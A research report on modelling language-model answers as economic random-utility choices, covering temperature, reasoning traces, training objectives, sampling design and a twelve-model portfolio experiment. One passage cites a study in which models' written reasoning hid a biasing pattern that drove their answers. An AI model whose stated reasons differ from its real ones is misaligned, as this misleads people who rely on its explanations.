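Buchanan and Foster's proof gives a separate random-utility model for each prompt, whereas economists test for one distribution of rankings that covers every menu.

A researcher can remove an option C in two ways, and the softmax formula guarantees unchanged odds between A and B in only one of them. If the software blocks the token "C" and rescales the other probabilities, the odds between A and B stay exactly the same because the network's scores haven't changed. If the researcher deletes C from the prompt, the network reads a different text and computes new scores for A and B, and nothing in the softmax formula keeps the gap between them the same. Only deleting C from the prompt offers a smaller menu in the economist's sense, so only that procedure can test IIA. Similarly, transitivity is guaranteed within one prompt because the logits are numbers and can't form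 a cycle, but rankings from three separate two-option prompts can.

With truncation, sampling is no longer equivalent to choice with Gumbel shocks, even within one prompt, because truncation gives some tokens zero probability, while Gumbel shocks would give every token some chance of being chosen. Buchanan and Foster turn truncation off for this reason.

### What choices reveal about noise and preference

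To get from logits to preferences, Buchanan and Foster assume that a logit is a utility in different units. Each option's logit equals κ × V plus a constant, where V is its utility and κ is a positive scale that stays the same in every prompt. The constant may differ between prompts, but it is the same for every option within a prompt and so cancels out of the odds:

p(a)/p(b) = exp((κ/T) × (V(a) − V(b)))

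The scale κ and the temperature T appear only as the ratio κ/T. A model with κ = 2 sampled at temperature 2 chooses each option with the same probability as a model with κ = 1 sampled at temperature 1. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell strong preferences with a lot of noise from weak preferences with little noise. A researcher can work out κ if they know the temperature, but not if they use a commercial service that doesn't disclose it.

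Changing the temperature does not change the trade-offs between the features of an option. Buchanan and Foster write the utility of a portfolio as V = μ − β × M, where μ is the expected return in percent, M is the average squared return (the variance plus μ²), and β measures aversion to risk. Suppose one more percentage point of return raises the log odds of choosing a portfolio by 0.4, and one more unit of M lowers them by 0.002. Then β is 0.002/0.4, or 0.005. Halving the temperature doubles both effects, to 0.8 and 0.004, so β is still 0.005.

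The weights in Luce's rule are less robust, because temperature changes their ratios. So for one-token answers, researchers can largely ignore whether the noise comes from the model or the sampling procedure when they study how the model trades off return against risk, but not when they estimate how often it will pick the risky portfolio.

### Reasoning before the answer

Buchanan and Foster limit their claims to answers of one token, given without reasoning. When a model writes a reasoning trace first, the choice probability is an average over traces:

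p(a) = Σ p(trace) × p(a given trace)

Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, prove a version of this using the first token that settles the choice. The text before that token may be short, and it can vary between runs. For example, a model choosing between two brands of diapers may open one reply by naming a brand and another with a remark about the information provided. At the deciding token, the network gives each option a probability that depends on what it has written so far. Sun and Zhang show that the average of these probabilities over many runs equals the option's overall choice probability. They assume temperature 1 and no truncation because they use the network's unaltered probabilities. The formula also holds at other settings if one uses the probabilities altered by those settings at every step.

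Choice probabilities averaged over traces need not obey Luce's rule, even if the rule holds after each trace. Suppose a model chooses between a risky fund a and a safe fund b after writing one of two traces, each with probability 0.5. The weights of a and b are 9 and 1 after a trace about growth, and 1 and 9 after a trace about safety. The overall probability of a is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

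A third fund, c, is just like a and has the same weight as a after either trace. When c is added to the menu, a, b and c have probabilities 9/19, 1/19 and 9/19 after the growth trace, and 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11 after the safety trace. The averages are about 0.28, 0.44 and 0.28, so the odds of a to b fall from even to about 0.65 to 1, which violates IIA. These choices still fit random utility. If each trace has the same probability on every menu, drawing a trace and then a ranking is equivalent to drawing a ranking from one fixed distribution.

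But a language model writes its trace after reading the menu, so changing the menu may change the probability of each trace. Replace c with a fund d that is clearly worse than a and has weight 0.1 after either trace. If the growth trace still had probability 0.5, a's probability would fall from 0.50 to 0.495. Suppose instead that comparing d with a makes the model more likely to write about growth, raising the probability of that trace to 0.7. Then a's probability is 0.7 × 0.891 + 0.3 × 0.099, or about 0.65. Adding d has raised a's probability, which violates regularity, so no random-utility model can produce these choices.

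Traces can depend on the menu in some ways without causing this problem. Gul and colleagues study a chooser who first picks an attribute by Luce's rule, then picks among the options that have it. In their example, airline r flies to two destinations, s flies only to the first and t only to the second. The traveller is equally likely to want either destination and doesn't care about the airline. When choosing from {r, s}, the traveller always takes r to the second destination and takes it half the time to the first, so r's probability is 3/4. It is also 3/4 from {r, t}, but 1/2 from all three. Under Luce's rule, the pairwise choices would give r three times the weight of each rival, and so a probability of 3/5 from all three.

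If no available airline flies to a destination, that destination drops out, and the odds among the remaining destinations stay the same. Gul and colleagues prove that every chooser of this kind fits random utility, so a menu can remove irrelevant considerations without violating it. Fund d is different because it changes the odds between two considerations that were already relevant.

Reasoning also weakens the result about trade-offs. Temperature affects a reasoning model's trace as well as its final answer, so an estimate of β from the model's answers may change with temperature.

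### Training shapes the proportions

The main argument for counting the randomness as the model's own is that training sets the probabilities of all the tokens, not just which token is most likely. A language model first learns by predicting existing text. Its loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in some context 60 percent of texts continue with A and 40 percent with B. A model that gives A probability q and B the rest has an average loss of −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6. The loss there is 0.67, compared with 1.85 at q = 0.99. Training uses the logits without dividing them by a temperature, so it fits the distribution at temperature 1.

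Developers then often train the model to earn rewards, for example for answers that people prefer. Many add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. For a choice among a few answers, the objective is

Σ p(a) × r(a) − η × Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a))

where r(a) is the reward for answer a, q(a) is its probability under the reference model, and η is the weight on the penalty. The second sum, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise.

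Let Z be the sum of q(a) × exp(r(a)/η) over all answers, and let p*(a) = q(a) × exp(r(a)/η) / Z. The objective then equals η × ln Z minus η times the divergence of p from p*. The first term doesn't depend on p, and the divergence is smallest when p equals p*, so the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to q(a) × exp(r(a)/η). Rafailov and colleagues built a widely used training method on this formula in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

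This optimum is random. Suppose the reference model is split evenly between A and B, A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0, and η is 1. The best policy answers A with probability 0.73 and scores 0.62 on the objective. Always answering A earns the full reward but incurs a penalty of 0.69, for a score of 0.31. Answering B with probability 0.27 is therefore part of the optimal policy, even though B earns less reward.

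The formula also gives temperature 1 a special status. Sampling a one-token answer at any other temperature raises both the reference probabilities and the reward term to a power, and with more than two possible answers, the resulting distribution is generally not the best policy for any penalty weight. On this view, sampling at temperature 1 shows the choice rule that training produced, and any other temperature alters that rule.

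A trainer can also set choice probabilities directly. Buchanan and Foster picked a value of β, calculated the log odds it implied between two portfolios, and trained a small open-weight model to reduce the squared gap between its log odds and those targets. The training specified how often the model should pick each portfolio as well as which one it should favour. The model came close to the intended β on menus it had not seen.

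This argument has limits. Training stops before the policy reaches the optimum. Some newer training recipes drop the penalty, and without it the best policy puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward. Developers also include the penalty mostly to keep the model from degenerating as training raises its reward, not because they want it to choose at random. The argument does show that the proportions at temperature 1 are a product of training, but not that they express the model's preference for mixing, since the objective that rewards the mixture is the trainer's.

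### Objections to calling it the model's choice

Someone outside the model sets the temperature. A person's choices may vary too, but nobody can directly set how consistent they are while leaving the person's tastes unchanged. Those who emphasise training can reply that temperature 1 is the natural setting, but this doesn't help a user whose product runs at 0.3. For that user, the chooser is the network and its temperature setting together, so measurements at temperature 1 describe a different chooser.

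A second objection is that the draw has nothing to do with reasons. Suppose a model gives a one-token answer to the same prompt twice, first A and then B. Apart from rounding, the network performs the same calculation both times, and the only difference is a number from a random number generator. When a person switches from tea to coffee, something about them has usually changed, such as their mood or what came to mind, and a psychologist can at least look for it.

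The network sets the probability of A at 0.60 rather than 0.95, and the random number generator determines that this particular reply is B. For one-token answers, the proportions at temperature 1 can therefore reasonably count as a property of the trained model, but we learn nothing about the model from any single answer that we would not learn from another run.

The objection is weaker for models that reason before answering. Once two runs differ by one token, the network processes different text and performs different calculations in each. In the example of the two funds, the early draws determine whether the model writes about growth or safety, and the answer follows from what it wrote. This is more like a person who thinks of different considerations on different days. Still, the written reasons may not be the ones that determine the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They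 Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always A. This made models more likely to answer A, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

The probabilities may also measure something other than preference. Sun and Zhang call them the model's belief, and suggest reading a brand's probability as the market share the model perceives, perhaps derived from consumer data in its training text. The training loss, −ln p, supports this reading, because a model trained only to predict text gives A a probability of 0.60 if 60 percent of similar texts continue with A. Such a probability is a forecast of the text, and need not mean that the model itself is undecided between the options.

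Reward training makes the forecasting interpretation less natural, since it changes the probabilities to earn reward rather than to match text. A researcher could test the interpretation by asking the model in separate conversations which option it would choose and which option most people would choose. Choice frequencies that matched its forecasts across many menus would favour the forecasting interpretation. If the model chose A 95 percent of the time but predicted that 60 percent of people would, its choices would not be a simple report of what people do. A defender of the interpretation could still answer that the model is predicting what an AI assistant would write, which is harder to rule out.

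### How economists explain randomness in people

Human choices raise the same problem. Gul and colleagues cite an experiment by Sippel (1997) in which 11 of 12 subjects chose differently when offered the same options again. Economists have attributed such reversals to error, limited attention, or deliberate randomization. Each explanation suggests something to look for in a language model.

#### Error

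According to the error account, a person has a settled preference and sometimes fails to act on it. Gul and colleagues reject this as a general account and instead treat random choice as the behaviour of someone doing as well as their limited attention and ability allow. Buchanan and Foster's view of language models is closer to the error account, since they treat the logits as the preference and describe the random part as "only the decoding noise".

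In one-token answers, the softmax formula guarantees that the most probable option stays the same at every temperature, whatever the logits represent. This pattern is therefore not evidence for the error account, even though it looks like a stable preference under varying noise.

A better test would show the model one of its own minority answers in a new conversation and ask whether to keep or change it. The minority answers would look like slips if the model usually returned to the majority answer, whichever answer it was shown, but not if it kept whatever it was shown. The test would need a control, because models often agree with whatever text they are given. The researcher could present the same answers as someone else's and check whether the model keeps those just as often.

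#### Costly attention

In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay study a person who doesn't know exactly how good each option is and can find out more at a cost. The cost is proportional to how much the new information reduces uncertainty, as information theory measures it. The person decides what to learn and then picks the option that looks best. The resulting choice probabilities are proportional to

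p₀(a) × exp(v(a)/η)

where v(a) is the true value of option a, η is now the price of information, and p₀(a) is how often the person would choose a on average across all the situations that might arise. If information is expensive, the person mostly follows habit, and if it is cheap, the person nearly always finds the best option.

This is the same formula as the one for reward training, with the person's habit, p₀, in place of the reference model. But p₀ is determined by the person's own optimization and can change when an option is added to the menu. Matějka and McKay show that their model can therefore violate regularity, unlike a model with fixed utilities plus Gumbel noise.

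Varying how easy the prompt is to read would help distinguish the attention account from error. A researcher could hold the temperature fixed and present the returns of two funds either in one line or scattered through ten pages of irrelevant detail. If the longer version made the model's choices more random and moved them towards some habitual option, that would favour the attention account. Raising the stakes would not distinguish the two accounts, because larger differences in utility make choices more consistent under both.

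The account fits reasoning models better than one-token answers. A standard network does the same amount of computation on a given prompt whatever the stakes, so it cannot save effort on a one-token answer. A reasoning model can vary how much it writes before answering. If it wrote longer traces on harder prompts, and answered more consistently after longer traces, it would resemble a person who spends effort to get information.

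#### Deliberate randomization

A person may also randomize on purpose. Machina proposed in 1985 that someone with a fixed preference over lotteries might prefer a random mixture of two options to either one alone. For example, a parent with one treat and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. The child who gets the treat can then vary from day to day even though the parent's preference stays the same.

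*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea and shows that a chooser who randomizes for this reason must violate regularity on some menus, because a mix of options can be worth more to the chooser than any one of them. If the parent can only give the treat to Ann or save it, the parent saves it, and Ann's probability of getting it is zero. If the parent can also give it to Ben, the parent tosses the coin, and Ann's probability rises to one half.

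A violation of regularity in a language model would therefore be evidence against fixed utilities with added noise, but it would not establish deliberate randomization, because costly attention and reasoning traces that depend on the menu can also produce violations.

Stronger evidence would come from a model that randomizes only where this serves a purpose. Sampling noise makes choices vary whenever two logits are close, whether or not variation is useful. A deliberate randomizer would vary its choices in a game where an opponent can exploit a predictable player, or where fairness calls for a lottery, and would answer consistently when randomizing brings no benefit. It should also choose an explicit coin toss when the menu includes one, and use a random-number tool when it has one. Some experiments on games give models such a tool.

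Researchers can tell human subjects in advance that a question will be repeated. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Agranov and Ortoleva told subjects they would face the same question three times in a row, and most still changed their answer at least once. Forgetting or a change of taste can hardly explain these changes.

A similar test on a language model could remove the sampling program's randomness. The researcher would ask for ten choices from the same menu in a single reply and use greedy decoding, which always takes the top-scoring token. If the model writes A six times and B four times, the variation must come from the network. The variation could still be a pattern copied from training text, so the researcher would also need to check that the mix of choices changes sensibly with the payoffs.

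## How to collect and estimate choice probabilities

A researcher can estimate a choice probability by counting sampled answers or by reading the probabilities that the network computes. Counting works with any model and any kind of answer, but the result always has sampling error. Reading the probability of a one-token answer from an open-weight model takes a single calculation and has no sampling error. The researcher can then calculate the probabilities at any temperature by applying the softmax formula to the same logits.

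Reading the probabilities also reveals changes that a single answer would not show. Sun and Zhang imagine a model that chooses between Pampers and Huggies diapers by greedy decoding. A price cut that raises the probability of Pampers from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the model's answer, but one that raises it from 0.01 to 0.49 does not, although the increase is 24 times as large.

Error bars mean different things for counted answers and for logits. When Buchanan and Foster count answers, the standard error shows how much the result might differ in another batch. The logits are the same each time they read a given prompt, so any scatter around their fitted line shows where their utility formula fails to describe the model, and reading the same menus again would not reduce it.

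Some commercial services let researchers read a few token probabilities. Sun and Zhang obtained them for the 20 most probable tokens at each step, the most that OpenAI's interface then allowed. An option ranked below the top 20 would appear to have zero probability.

### Model belief

When an answer runs to several tokens, a researcher can combine the two methods by sampling the text and reading the probabilities at the token that settles the choice. Sun and Zhang call the result model belief. If P(j) is the probability of option j at that token, the belief in j is

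b(j) = P(j) / Σ P(k), where the sum runs over every option k on the menu.

At temperature 1 without truncation, the average belief equals the choice share, as the previous section explained. Suppose half of a model's replies open in a way that leads to a belief of 0.5 in Pampers, and the other half lead to a belief of 0.8. The average belief is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, and the model chooses Pampers in 65% of its replies.

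Belief varies less from run to run than the choice does. Code a choice of j as 1 and any other choice as 0. The law of total variance then gives

Var(choice) = Var(b) + average of b × (1 − b).

The last term is the randomness of the final draw, and it cannot be negative. In the example, the variance of the choice is 0.2275 and the variance of belief is 0.0225. A researcher who counts answers therefore needs about ten times as many runs as one who averages beliefs to get the same precision.

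Sun and Zhang compared the variance of choices and beliefs using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it to choose Pampers, Huggies or neither, and ran each prompt 1,000 times. Huggies cost 30 cents per diaper, and Pampers were tested at 16 prices from 25 to 40 cents. Choices and beliefs gave almost identical demand curves, but the average variance was 0.1109 for choices and 0.0046 for beliefs.

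They then fitted a multinomial logit, the economists' version of Luce's rule, with price as one of the variables affecting utility. The full set of choices used for fitting gave a price coefficient of −0.463. To come within 10 percent of that figure 95 percent of the time, they needed 93 runs per price when they counted choices and 5 when they used beliefs, about 19 times fewer. To come within 5 percent, they needed 383 and 16 runs, about 24 times fewer.

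The size of the saving depends on how much of the randomness comes from the deciding token. GPT-4o usually named a brand within its first few words, after an opening such as "I would choose", so most of the randomness came from that token. If belief is always 0 or 1, as it is when a reasoning trace has already settled the answer, the last term of the formula is zero and the two variances are equal.

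The first section of this report described a model that answers A with probability 0.99 after 60 percent of its traces and 0.01 after the rest. The variance is 0.2404 for its choices and 0.2305 for its probability of A after each trace. Reading these probabilities instead of recording choices would reduce the number of runs needed by only about 4 percent, because nearly all the variation comes from which trace the model writes.

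Sun and Zhang mention two further difficulties with reasoning models. The provider may hide the reasoning trace, and a model that weighs several options in its trace may have no clear token where it decides. Asking for the decision before the explanation helps with the second problem, but they warn that it can miss important turning points in the reasoning. Because the model then chooses without reasoning first, this approach also measures a different kind of choice.

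### How many answers to collect

The standard error of a choice frequency is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the choice probability and n is the number of answers. With p = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many answers.

An option with a true probability of 3 percent would be missing from about 5 percent of samples of 100 answers, so a count of zero doesn't rule out a probability that high. The table gives both figures for several sample sizes.

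| Answers | Standard error at p = 0.5 | 95 percent upper limit on p after zero choices |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0% |
| 480 | 2.3 points | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.03% |

Testing a choice model takes more answers than estimating a single share, because the test compares estimates from different menus and each estimate has sampling error. Suppose a test of IIA uses two menus, each with 100 answers that name either a or b, and the two are equally likely. The log odds of a against b have a standard error of 0.2 on each menu, so the change between menus has a standard error of about 0.28. For the change to reach two standard errors, the odds must go from even to about 1.8 to 1, which raises a's share of these answers from 50 to 64 percent.

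Small violations of random utility take far more answers to detect. In the earlier example, the four shares were 0.20, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.17, and the Block–Marschak sum was −0.01. The values of p(1 − p) for these shares add up to 0.609, so with n answers per menu the standard error of the sum is the square root of 0.609/n. For −0.01 to be two standard errors below zero, n must be about 24,000, or almost 100,000 answers over the four menus.

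Even with that many answers, sampling error would leave the estimate short of two standard errors about half the time. Detecting the violation 80 percent of the time would take about 49,000 answers per menu. A violation of −0.05 requires far fewer, since about 1,000 answers per menu put it at two standard errors.

The number of answers needed also grows quickly with the number of options. Four options make 11 menus of two or more, and 60 combinations of menu and listing order (12 for the pairs, 24 for the triples and 24 for the full menu). At 100 answers per combination, the experiment requires 6,000 answers. Ten options make 1,013 menus and nearly ten million combinations.

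A complete experiment on four options also has 28 Block–Marschak sums that could be negative. If a sum's true value is zero, its estimate will fall at least two standard errors below zero about 2 percent of the time. A researcher who checks all 28 therefore needs a stricter cutoff, which means collecting more answers to detect a truly negative sum.

When answers are one token long, reading their probabilities from the model takes far fewer queries than repeated sampling. The four menus in the example have 38 listing orders in total, so 38 readings from an open-weight model would give the Block–Marschak sum, averaged over listing orders, with no sampling error.

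### When a share is exactly 0 or 1

If a model picks a in all 100 answers, the estimated odds of a over b are 100 to 0 and the log odds are infinite. Fitting this result exactly with Luce's rule would require a weight of zero for b, but the rule allows only positive weights.

Fitting a logit can also fail when the answers never vary at a given price. Suppose a language model always picks Pampers when the price of Pampers is 33 cents or less, and always picks Huggies when it is higher. A steeper demand curve always fits these answers better, so the best-fitting price coefficient is minus infinity. Statisticians call this separation. The software eventually stops at some large negative number, which is a poor measure of the model's price sensitivity.

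Separation probably explains one result in the diaper study. When Sun and Zhang used one choice per price, the price coefficient averaged −8.754 with an average standard error of 138, far from the −0.463 from the full data. They do not name a cause, but 13 single answers can easily all be one choice below some price and the other choice above it. Beliefs from the same number of runs gave −0.468 with a standard error of 0.264, because beliefs are fractions and do not divide this way.

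Collecting more answers doesn't help if the model hardly ever chooses one of the options. From 13,000 choices, Sun and Zhang estimated intercepts of 32.0 for Pampers and 29.4 for Huggies, each with a standard error of 47. They suggest that the prompt may not have brought out clear brand preferences, but a more likely reason is that the intercepts compare each brand with "neither". The ten most common reply patterns made up about 95 percent of all replies, and all of them named a brand. With so few choices of "neither", the data provide little information about how strongly the model prefers either brand to that option. The gap between the two brands' intercepts is much more stable, at about 2.6 for both choices and beliefs.

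When a model never chooses one of two options, a common fix is to add half an answer to each count. Counts of 100 to 0 become 100.5 to 0.5, which gives log odds of 5.3. Counts of 480 to 0 give 6.9, so the estimate depends on how many answers the researcher collected. Reporting an upper limit on the probability of the unchosen option, such as "below 3 percent", is more honest.

Choosing more informative menus also helps. An answer from a menu with a 99/1 split carries only about 4 percent as much information about the log odds as one from an even split. To estimate risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster left out pairs in which one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk. They then used an algorithm to select the remaining pairs that best separated the effects of return and risk. If extra return always came with a proportional amount of extra risk, they could not have separated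 the two effects with any number of answers.

### Counterbalancing

Counterbalancing means showing each option equally often in each position and under each label, so that position effects don't favour any one option. Buchanan and Foster showed every pair of portfolios twice, with the labels A and B swapped the second time. They then calculated the difference

Δz = ½ × (Δu − Δu′)

where Δu is the log odds of A over B in the original prompt and Δu′ is the same quantity after the swap. Suppose Δu is 1.4 and Δu′ is −0.6. The preference for the portfolio that was originally labelled A is then ½ × (1.4 + 0.6) = 1.0. Half the sum, 0.4, is the advantage of being labelled A and listed first.

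This correction assumes that position adds the same amount to the log odds in both prompts. Averaging the two shares doesn't need that assumption, but it understates the preference when the position effect is strong. If the preference is 1.0 and the position effect is 4 in log odds, the portfolio gets 99.3 percent of choices when listed first and 4.7 percent when listed second. The average is 52 percent, although the preference alone would give 73 percent.

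When choices are pooled across listing orders, a share near one half can come from a model that almost always takes the first option, as Foster found in some games. Researchers should therefore report the share for each listing order alongside the pooled figure.

With more options, full counterbalancing requires many more prompts. A menu of four has 24 listing orders, and crossing them with the 24 ways of assigning letters gives 576 prompts. A smaller design uses the four rotations a-b-c-d, b-c-d-a, c-d-a-b and d-a-b-c, which put each option in each position once. However, a comes before b in three of the four. Adding the reverse of each list gives eight orders, in which each option appears twice in each position and comes before each other option half the time. The satisficing test in an earlier section still needs separate results for particular orders.

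Researchers also have to decide how to balance using more versions of the prompt against collecting more answers to each version. Suppose the true share averages 50 percent but varies between versions with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 12 versions and 40 answers to each, the standard error of the estimated average is about 6.1 points. Doubling the answers to 80 per version only lowers it to 6.0, while using 24 versions with 20 answers each lowers it to 4.6 with the original total of 480 answers.

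This calculation applies when a researcher wants to generalise beyond the wordings tested. Foster accounts for the same concern by treating the 12 prompt versions as clusters when estimating how choices respond to payoffs. A later section examines the further problem of whether repeated answers from one model count as answers from one subject or many.

### Invalid answers and split labels

Some replies don't contain a usable choice. Foster rejected replies that broke the required format, named a letter that wasn't an option, refused to choose, or reached the output length limit. He then drew more replies until he had enough valid ones.

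Discarding invalid replies biases the result if replies favoring one option are invalid more often. Suppose a model would choose A 60 percent of the time, but its reasoning is longer when it would choose B, and the length limit cuts off a fifth of those replies. A would then make up 0.60/0.92, or about 65 percent, of the valid replies.

Invalid replies in Foster's experiment were similarly uneven. With reasoning on and a limit of 16,384 tokens, 285 of 3,024 replies from Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model, were cut off. Nearly all came from the games with unequal prizes, the ones that tested how the model responds to payoffs. With the limit doubled, only 7 of 8,648 replies were cut off.

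High temperatures also produce invalid replies. Foster kept a temperature only if at least 95 percent of the first batch of replies were valid. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8 passed at 1.25, but its share of valid replies fell to about 85 percent at 1.5. A simple safeguard is to report the range of choice shares that would be possible if every invalid reply had been a valid choice. With 57 choices of A, 38 of B and 5 invalid replies, A's share of the valid replies is 60 percent, but it could have been from 57 to 62 percent if all five had been valid.

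Researchers who read probabilities face a similar problem, because the model assigns some probability to tokens outside the menu. Buchanan and Foster found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, put about a quarter of its probability on such tokens. Rescaling the probabilities of A and B to sum to 1 gives the split among direct answers, but does not show how the other replies would have ended.

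Part of the missing probability may belong to the options, since many vocabularies have separate tokens for "A" with and without a space in front. Suppose the plain tokens have probabilities of 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B, and the tokens with a space have 0.20 for A and 0.02 for B. In total, A leads by 0.50 to 0.42, but a researcher who read only the plain tokens would conclude that B leads. Buchanan and Foster add up all the versions of each label before comparing them.

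Longer names can span several tokens. The probability of a whole name is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of each later token given those before it. If two names start the same way, like Bank of America and Bank of Ireland, the shared opening doesn't show which one was chosen, so Sun and Zhang read on to the first token that leaves only one option possible. In most replies that token was the letter P or H after a marker for bold type, but in about 1 percent it was the longer fragment "Pamp".

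### Temperature limits and hidden settings

As of November 2026, many commercial models no longer let researchers choose the temperature. The rules vary by model and sometimes depend on whether reasoning is on.

- **OpenAI:** A user's post on the company's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.1 and allows only the default of 1. According to a table compiled by users on the same forum, in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none". Foster ran the newer GPT-6 Luna at temperature 1 with reasoning on, which doesn't show whether it accepts other values.
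- **Anthropic:** OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many providers' models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists them as removed from Claude Sonnet 5 too. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts them, since Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) discuss requests to that model with non-default values. Foster had to run Claude Haiku 5.5 at its default temperature.
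- **Google:** Foster ran Gemini 3.8 Flash at temperature 1, so its interface accepts at least that value.

It is more dangerous for a service to ignore a setting than to reject it, because the researcher may misread the results. For example, a researcher who requested temperatures of 0.5 and 1 would get both batches of answers at the default temperature, and might conclude that temperature has no effect on the model's choices. Researchers who want to vary temperature now mostly need to run open-weight models on their own hardware.

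Access to token probabilities can also depend on the reasoning setting. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI returns them only when reasoning effort is "none", so researchers can't calculate model belief for the model's reasoned answers, although doing so might not have reduced the number of samples needed by much.

Some providers also fix the truncation. Moonshot AI sets top-p at 0.95 for Kimi K2.6 and doesn't let users change it. At that setting, if three options had probabilities of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04 in a one-token answer, their measured shares would approach 62.5, 37.5 and 0 percent. When a model reasons before answering, truncation applies to every token of the reasoning trace, so its effect on the final shares is hard to predict.

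Anthropic's notes also mention a watermark in generated text. Some watermarking methods replace the ordinary random draw with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding text. If a provider used such a method, repeated answers to the same prompt might not be independent, in which case the standard errors above would be too small.

### Variation from the serving system

Sun and Zhang found that model belief varied between runs of the same prompt even at temperature zero. They suggest the cause may lie in the internal workings of OpenAI's service but did not investigate it. The rounding differences described earlier are one possible cause.

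A 70/30 split at temperature zero may reflect rounding differences between two nearly tied options rather than a 70 percent choice probability. Researchers who read probabilities from a commercial service should repeat some readings to see how much they vary. They should also sample answers on a few menus and check that the average probability of each option matches the share of answers that choose it.

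Researchers who control their hardware can also use temperature zero to test whether a model's choices depend on the options' letters or listing order. Foster ran each prompt version once with greedy decoding, so differences between versions could not come from random sampling.

A provider may also change the model during an experiment. Sun and Zhang requested a dated version of GPT-4o, which protects against this. One of the Google models in Buchanan and Foster's list has an identifier ending in "latest", and such names can start pointing to a newer model without warning. If a researcher collected all the answers for {a, b} on Monday and all those for {a, b, c} on Friday, a model change on Wednesday could look like a violation of IIA. Sending the requests for all menus in random order spreads the effect of any such change evenly across the menus.

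## Experiments that fit choice models to language-model choices

Fitted choice models usually predict which option a language model will favour, but they predict how often it will choose that option much less reliably. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment shows this most clearly because it both varies the options on the menu and adds new ones, and because it uses logits instead of counts for seven of its twelve language models.

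### Portfolio choices by twelve models

Buchanan and Foster built their menus from 170 portfolios with expected returns from 2 to 18 percent and standard deviations from 10 to 55 percent. In June 2026 they tested seven open-weight models and five commercial ones. The two OpenAI models date from 2024. None of the models reasoned before answering in the main experiment, so the results describe quick one-token answers.

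The tests of open-weight models needed only one reading of the logits per prompt. Those of the OpenAI and Anthropic models used 20 to 50 answers per prompt, depending on the test, sampled at temperature 1. Google's service returned the probabilities of the first token, so most tests of its model needed only one query, but the test that estimated its attitude to risk still used 20 sampled answers per prompt.

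Six tests each produced an index from 0 to 1:

- **Completeness:** how much probability the model puts on the labels it was offered.
- **Reflexivity:** whether two identical portfolios get equal probability.
- **Monotonicity:** whether the model favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk.
- **Transitivity:** whether a model that favours a over b, and b over c, also favours a over c.
- **Continuity:** whether the odds pass through even as one portfolio changes gradually from worse than a reference portfolio to better.
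- **IIA:** whether the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a third, worse than both, joins the menu.

Every model scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The table gives three of the other indices, along with the scale κ (the rise in log odds per extra percentage point of expected return, other things equal) and the risk aversion β.

| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | IIA | κ | β |
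|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
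| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

The lowest transitivity score, 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5, is well above the roughly 0.5 expected if coin tosses decided the favourite in each pair. (The article's text gives the lowest score as 0.957, but its table gives 0.857.) Some of Haiku's cycles may be due to sampling error, since the test used 50 answers per pair, 25 for each of the two presentations. If Haiku's true probability of choosing one portfolio were 55 percent, the majority of 50 answers would favour the other about one time in five.

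Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 8B both have perfect monotonicity scores (1.000), but these show only that the better portfolio was always the more likely choice. When one portfolio returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percent and the other returns 5 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percent, the fitted equations imply that Gemma 4 chooses the worse one about once in 100,000 answers at temperature 1, and that Llama 3.1 8B chooses it about 42 percent of the time.

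### Identical portfolios, near-certain answers

When A and B describe the same portfolio, a chooser that ignored labels and position would pick A half the time. The reflexivity index is twice the share of choices that go to the less popular label. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at about 58 to 42 on average. But nine of the twelve models chose one label more than 95 percent of the time, and Qwen 3 14B chose its less popular label about once in 2,200 answers.

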